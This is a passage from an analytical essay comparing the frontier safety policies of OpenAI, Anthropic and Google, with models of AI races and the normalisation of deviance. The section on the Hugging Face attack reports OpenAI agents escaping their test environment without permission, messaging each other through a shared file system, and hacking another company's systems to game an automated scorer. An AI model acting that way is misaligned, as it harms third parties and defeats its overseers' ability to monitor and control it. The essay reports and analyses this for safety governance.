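In the same document, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This gave it a stated reason to keep racing until the point at which it had promised to stop. The promise may still have been worth making, because if a rival believed it, that rival would expect to gain a powerful helper by being careful.

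### The 2026 principles

Altman set out five principles for OpenAI in April 2026: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise to stop and assist. In the closest passage, he predicts that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

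Altman's statement is broader than the Charter in one way, because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead. But he only expects such periods and doesn't say what would trigger one, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word.

Under "empowerment", Altman promises users very broad latitude, then sets a precautionary default. He says that OpenAI will minimize harm by "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and will loosen its limits as evidence comes in. He doesn't say how much uncertainty calls for caution or what evidence would be enough, and leaves those details to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

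It isn't clear whether the Charter is still in force. OpenAI keeps it on its website and describes it in the present tense as the principles it uses, and Altman did not withdraw it. However, OpenAI (2026) named only the five newer principles as its guide when it published a policy agenda in June. Both documents can be in force, since they don't contradict each other. But Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, and he gave no reason for leaving the Charter's most demanding promise out of the newer principles, so a rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

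In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI's non-profit said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. In its filing for 2024, it said only that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics saw the removal of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI's priorities had changed.

The Charter's mission statement did not contain "safely" in 2018 either, and the newer tax filing uses almost the same sentence, so the word's absence is weaker evidence that OpenAI has become less committed to safety than it seems. The Charter went on to say that OpenAI would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", so the company had not forgotten safety when it left the word out. Having "safely" in a tax filing never required anyone to hold back a model, and losing the promise to stop competing would matter much more. The removal of the words about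 financial return may also be better evidence of the pressures on the company.

OpenAI has since raised the possibility of a ceiling on capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that keeping people in control is a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Neither the Charter nor the April principles raise that possibility. The statement, which OpenAI offered as a starting point for shared safety standards, also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

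### Anthropic and the pessimistic scenario

Anthropic came closer to stating the default outright in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay it published in March 2023. The essay describes scenarios ranging from optimistic ones, where existing methods are nearly enough to make advanced AI safe, to pessimistic ones, where nobody can make it safe. In the pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence that advanced AI can't be made safe and raise the alarm.

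Anthropic thought that signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, so it decided it should act as though it might be in one until it had enough evidence that it was not. This applies the default to the whole problem of AI safety rather than to one model. The essay is much vaguer about what evidence would be enough, and no single test could supply it.

The same essay also argued for building frontier models, partly because some safety research is only possible on very capable systems. Someone who thought the pessimistic scenario might be true could object that building them adds to the danger. Anthropic answered that a careful developer at the frontier is better placed to find out which scenario is true. Its later policy had to specify when such a developer would stop building.

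### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it was the first policy of its kind, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. Williams and Freund work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". It would pause if it could not put the required measures in place before a model reached the next capability level. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, with a serious penalty if it failed to meet it.

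The first version also contained some precise rules about testing. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model which passed would still be below the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. (Effective computing power counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra hardware.)

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer because its methods could not predict that reliably.

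Version 2.0, in October 2024, changed the rules that Anthropic had struggled to follow. The interval between tests became six months, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, and a general requirement to show that a model was far enough below the threshold replaced the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the short interval had led to rushed tests, and a good test finished three days late is better than a poor one finished on time. But it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has stretched the meaning of "far enough" than whether it has missed a three-month deadline.

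Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it had built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Later that month Anthropic applied the narrowed standard to Claude Opus 4.

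The timing invites suspicion. Anthropic replied that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. That is a fair argument about the most likely route, but it doesn't show that insider theft would be harmless, since the thief could pass the weights on to others.

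The promise to pause also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, and said Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the pause was binding.

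### What replaced it

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic described giving up its promise to pause as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's caution achieves little unless others are cautious too. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

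The plans and the recommendations differ a good deal:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans regardless | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced groups |
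| Being trusted with enough access to commit catastrophic sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the level of risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, checks on the models' behaviour and outside review | A strong argument covering users, thieves, the developer's own staff and the models themselves |

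The gap is widest for sabotage, because a company can describe a risk in detail without showing that the risk is low. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on sabotage but says it can't guarantee that it will.

The recommendations for the two most advanced thresholds would probably also require Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against state-level attackers stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had previously presented such security as something it would achieve on its own.

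Anthropic replaced the pause with two public documents. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If this marginal-risk argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, and Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to get governments to act.

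The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" but not hard commitments. Some were easy to meet. One was to launch a set of unconventional security research projects. The company had done so by 2 April, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic also set a harder goal, which was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters that at least matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' results from April to September 2026, and judged the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself, but the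 achievement is still more specific than most safety policies require.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains what is left of the promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated research, and it covers two main situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

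Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, a careful competitor will have one in two months, and a third company says nothing about its safeguards. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. One secretive or reckless company is enough to keep the second commitment from applying, however careful the others are. A promise to slow down would be most useful in a mixed case like this.

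Anthropic's third commitment is weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match with similar effort, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

The definition of a highly capable model therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the increase.

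Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress stays constant, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, but AI kept it at ninefold. Two years of threefold gains multiply to ninefold, so AI would be fitting two years of progress into one, yet the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement.

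That is a sensible definition of a runaway, but it works less well as the trigger for everything that now depends on it, including the two promises to delay and the only automatic requirement for a full outside review. A model that had doubled the pace of research could be very dangerous without triggering any of these measures.

### Was the rewrite an improvement?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its own view would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option because they think a company should be honest about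 its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow.

They report that Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

One threshold in Anthropic's old safety policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a full argument that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

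Defenders can accurately say that Anthropic abandoned a threshold that had become impossible to judge, and that it still published a report on sabotage risk. Critics are also right that it moved the threshold just as its models reached it. The incentive problem is real, but removing the consequences of a bad finding gives up a lot to solve it. Giving the decision to somebody outside the company would also have helped, and would have kept those consequences in place.

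Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted governments to act, and that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding any transparency. And they argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

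They suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. These would have imposed little burden, and competition does not easily explain why Anthropic left them out.

Anthropic remains free to pause. It added a sentence saying so in April, after readers found version 3.0 unclear on the point, and the policy now says the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it. Anthropic used this freedom in November 2026 to delay its next training run, as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced. The freedom is still much weaker than a duty to pause, since every company has it.

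Anthropic can also change the policy fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the last, version 3.4, as current in early December.

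At least 200 Anthropic employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. An outside firm reviews each year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

### Google's framework

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was the fourth edition in 23 months and was still the latest five months later, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

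The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model that crosses a lower alert threshold may reach such a level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe", so that some precautions start earlier.

One tracked level is the only threshold in Google's framework with the precautionary default written into its definition. A model reaches this level when it is stealthy enough and aware enough of its own situation that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally.

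The critical level for accelerating research is almost the opposite, because a model reaches it once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. Google would then recommend stronger security for the model's weights after the acceleration had happened, though the alert threshold might give some warning.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, but gives Google a lot of discretion in judging that case. In deciding whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable, Google may consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. The framework recommends a security level for each threshold, but Google may use a lower one if its protection matches what other companies give similar models,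 or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

This makes marginal risk part of the ordinary procedure. Anthropic's policy requires board approval and a written comparison when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role, while Google's requires neither. Google does acknowledge that some of its precautions will do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. The same concern led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

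The framework is least specific about who makes decisions. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomes the tracked levels and the tighter security but complains that readers can't tell who may block a release, or what happens when people inside the company disagree. The researcher also objects that Google never explains the difference between significant and severe harm, which is all that separates the two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

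OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is clearer on this point, since it names the groups that advise, decide and oversee. It also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

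| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds for capability or use | Alert thresholds, five critical levels and two tracked levels | High or Critical capability in three areas |
| Main promise | Keep its weapons safeguards and report publicly on risk | Reduce risk to an acceptable level before release, with a safety case at critical levels | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
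| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" | Company leadership, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| If competitors are less careful | The main promises to delay mostly lapse | Their models count towards accepting a risk | It may relax its requirements, and must say so |
| Changing the policy | The board approves, after consulting the trust | Corporate governance bodies review it at least once a year | A rewrite has been under way since August 2026 |

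All three companies have reserved the right to do less if their competitors do less. They differ in how visible that would be, and an outsider would find it hardest to notice at Google.

### Grading the policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver. The policies share elements such as capability thresholds but can still differ in quality, which two studies from 2025 tried to assess.

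*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scores the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

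The 52% is the most useful of these numbers because it means that even the best-scoring company could have improved a lot by adopting its competitors' practices, without new research. The remaining 48 points would have required things that no developer was doing well. Almost no companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for risks that nobody had yet identified.

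The percentages depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company is 35% safe. The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came out after the study, would probably gain points for its public reports and lose some for no longer saying when the company would pause.

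Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined a single policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, much more closely. They classified its provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, then compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. They found that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to release systems with very dangerous capabilities. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

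The first finding is partly unfair, because OpenAI designed the framework for catastrophic risks and handles many other risks elsewhere. The second is more damaging, because if the leadership can reject the safety group's recommendations, the safeguards depend on the leadership's judgment, however detailed the thresholds are.

A safety policy can affect what a company does even if it guarantees nothing. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 after applying its own definition of Critical, though it could probably have argued that the definition was not met. The thresholds gave staff a standard they could cite, and outsiders could hold the company to it.

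Under the same kind of analysis, a few commitments in Anthropic's current policy would count as real guarantees, such as publishing a Risk Report at least every six months and keeping up its existing protections against weapons misuse. Outside the two situations that depend on competitors, nothing in the policy would oblige Anthropic to stop training a model because of a Risk Report's conclusions.

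## Caution when competitors do not wait: pacing, outside evaluators and law

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allow themselves to take fewer precautions if their competitors do. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how much one company's caution helps when its competitors are less cautious, which varies with the kind of harm.

Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each model has a 10% chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe this year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one company shuts its model down, the probability falls to 19%, so its caution helps even if the other two don't follow. Misuse is different because an attacker can choose between models. Someone who finds one company's filters too strict can try another's, so the total risk of misuse may hardly change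 until all three tighten their safeguards.

Attackers do look for alternatives. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience. But these ordinary attacks are weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could use the most capable models without safeguards.

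Caution can also cause a developer to lose its lead. If a less careful developer then reaches a dangerous capability first, that caution may have made things worse.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

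In this model, close races are the most dangerous. Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and each thinks that losing would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and it would, since a nearly 30% chance of success is better than losing. To rule this out, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2. Its score is then 0.6, which the other team can't beat even with no precautions, but the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were ahead by 0.5 instead of 0.2, it could keep its safety level at 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%.

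In another version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams has a capability that is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Their enmity *e* is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* increases its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it expects to gain *εse*/*µ*. However, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and has now made that win riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

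*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 60% |

Extra teams increase the danger because each one is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by skimping on safety. Doubling *µ* has the same effect as halving the enmity, because a higher *µ* reduces the advantage a team gets from skimping.

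Under the same equations, one team's caution lowers the risk of disaster, but much less when it has several rivals. Suppose enmity and *µ* are both 1, and one of three teams always takes complete precautions. If the other two know this and adjust, the careful team wins only about 4% of the time. The chance of disaster falls from 67% to about 50%, roughly what it would be if the careful team had never entered. In a two-team race, the same commitment reduces the risk from 50% to about 12%, because the other team has less need to skimp on precautions.

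The model's main weakness is that it assumes precautions always slow a team down. Some do, such as monitoring that uses computing power, but carelessness can also cause delays, as when OpenAI had to pause some of its training in 2026. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas several frontier AI systems are in use at once and developers keep releasing new ones. A careless company in third place could cause a disaster however careful the leader is. Nobody has measured the enmity between real companies or how much speed they gain by skimping on safety, so the percentages only illustrate which changes make a race more or less dangerous.

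### Would companies slow down by themselves?

A catastrophe would also ruin the companies involved, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when that reason is strong enough to make them careful. In its model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

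Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half the racing speed. If the firms slowed to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 10% a year. Both would be better off slowing down if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. But they might still race, because a firm that speeds up alone also takes profits from its rival.

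The firms race when the risk is low, but slowing down replaces racing as the stable outcome when the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Companies could therefore be stuck in a race that each would leave if it trusted the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder to slow down, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information to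 cut corners but not to respond when a rival does. Frontier developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them, and it supports letting outsiders see unreleased models.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three competing companies might go than they would under a common rule. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they could set one pace for everybody, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. This slower pace maximises the companies' own expected profits without counting anyone else's losses, so even selfish companies would prefer it if they could enforce it.

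The difference exists because a racing company counts only a third of the danger it adds and can win customers by arriving early. When one company in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The size of these effects is very uncertain. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that companies would race at that speed.

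In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in races by having 338 participants play a game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's risk of a setback at the end.

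The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the evidence is weaker than a confirmed prediction would be. The players were also risking their own winnings, not other people's lives. Still, the result suggests that a company may respond more to a rival's carelessness than to the size of the danger.

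### How caution wears away

A company can also abandon caution without deciding to. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

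Sociologists call it the normalisation of deviance when people come to accept a breach of safety norms because it has not yet led to disaster. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that this process reversed the burden of proof at NASA. Engineers at first had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

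They identify four causes and argue that all of them are present in AI companies:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work seem like an obstacle.
- **False assurance** leads people to treat a run of good luck as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, often just because they work in different teams.
- **Weak oversight** develops when regulators become too close to the companies they regulate. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

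Barkett and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that these cases show how the process works but not how often it leads to failure. Plenty of organisations face deadlines and divide work between teams without a fatal accident, so the argument is no basis for predicting whether an AI company will have a catastrophe. It does suggest what to look for, such as warnings that staff noticed and then explained away.

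### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several such warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a shared file system to exchange messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

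In July the agents were working on a set of very hard hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible. Without being asked, they broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. They had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

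The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and promises that the company will slow capability development when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. It also says that the managers who handled a related security problem in early July had not known about the agents' messages, though another team had seen some of them in May. This resembles what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy. False assurance may also have contributed, since the agents had been misbehaving for weeks without causing obvious harm outside the company.

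OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could study the agents' behaviour during the attack but not why OpenAI had missed the earlier warnings. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and allow deeper investigations of the most serious ones. Axios notes that Meta, like Anthropic, has since said its models hacked real systems during tests.

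### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Two months after the attack, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if the incident "had happened to them". He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar tendencies could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

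His advice applies the precautionary default to a company instead of a model. Until it had evidence otherwise, a developer would assume that its own monitoring could fail as OpenAI's did. That seems sensible when other developers have had similar incidents, and checking for the same weaknesses takes far less effort than recovering from an attack.

Amodei also called for the industry to slow down, though he thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so he doubts that researchers could have used the extra time. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models were misbehaving in ways that researchers could learn from, and AI was speeding up the development of its successors. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly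 reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer.

This is the same reasoning as in the forest example, where waiting is valuable only if somebody learns something. It is a good argument for slowing down now but a weaker one against having slowed down in 2023, because companies could have used that time to secure their model weights and build monitoring systems, and legislatures could have written laws. Amodei himself says one benefit of slowing down now is more time for public deliberation.

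He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek an agreement that includes China. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter urging the American government to back international work on the tools needed to slow frontier development.

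### The six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by example. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

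He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

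Anthropic decided that its precautions were not good enough for its next model and delayed the model until they improved. This fits the precautionary default well, because nobody could have shown that the model was dangerous before it existed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

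As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can study them.

The wait would apply to every significantly more capable model, whether or not anyone had found anything wrong with it, so in that respect it presumes harm. However, it would normally end on a fixed date, even if researchers still didn't know whether the model was safe. It would give them time to gather evidence without requiring anyone to produce it.

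### How much does it achieve?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would slow progress. His figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) are medians from very wide ranges:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
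| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply repeatedly, whereas the training delay happens once and doesn't stop other research. His estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

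Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

But if Anthropic uses the delay to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter far more than postponing danger by two or three days, which was not the delay's main purpose. Lifland's figure doesn't measure this benefit, and the public can't yet tell how large it is.

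Some people doubt that the delay is real. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need its computers for later stages of training anyway. An outsider can't rule this out without seeing the company's plans.

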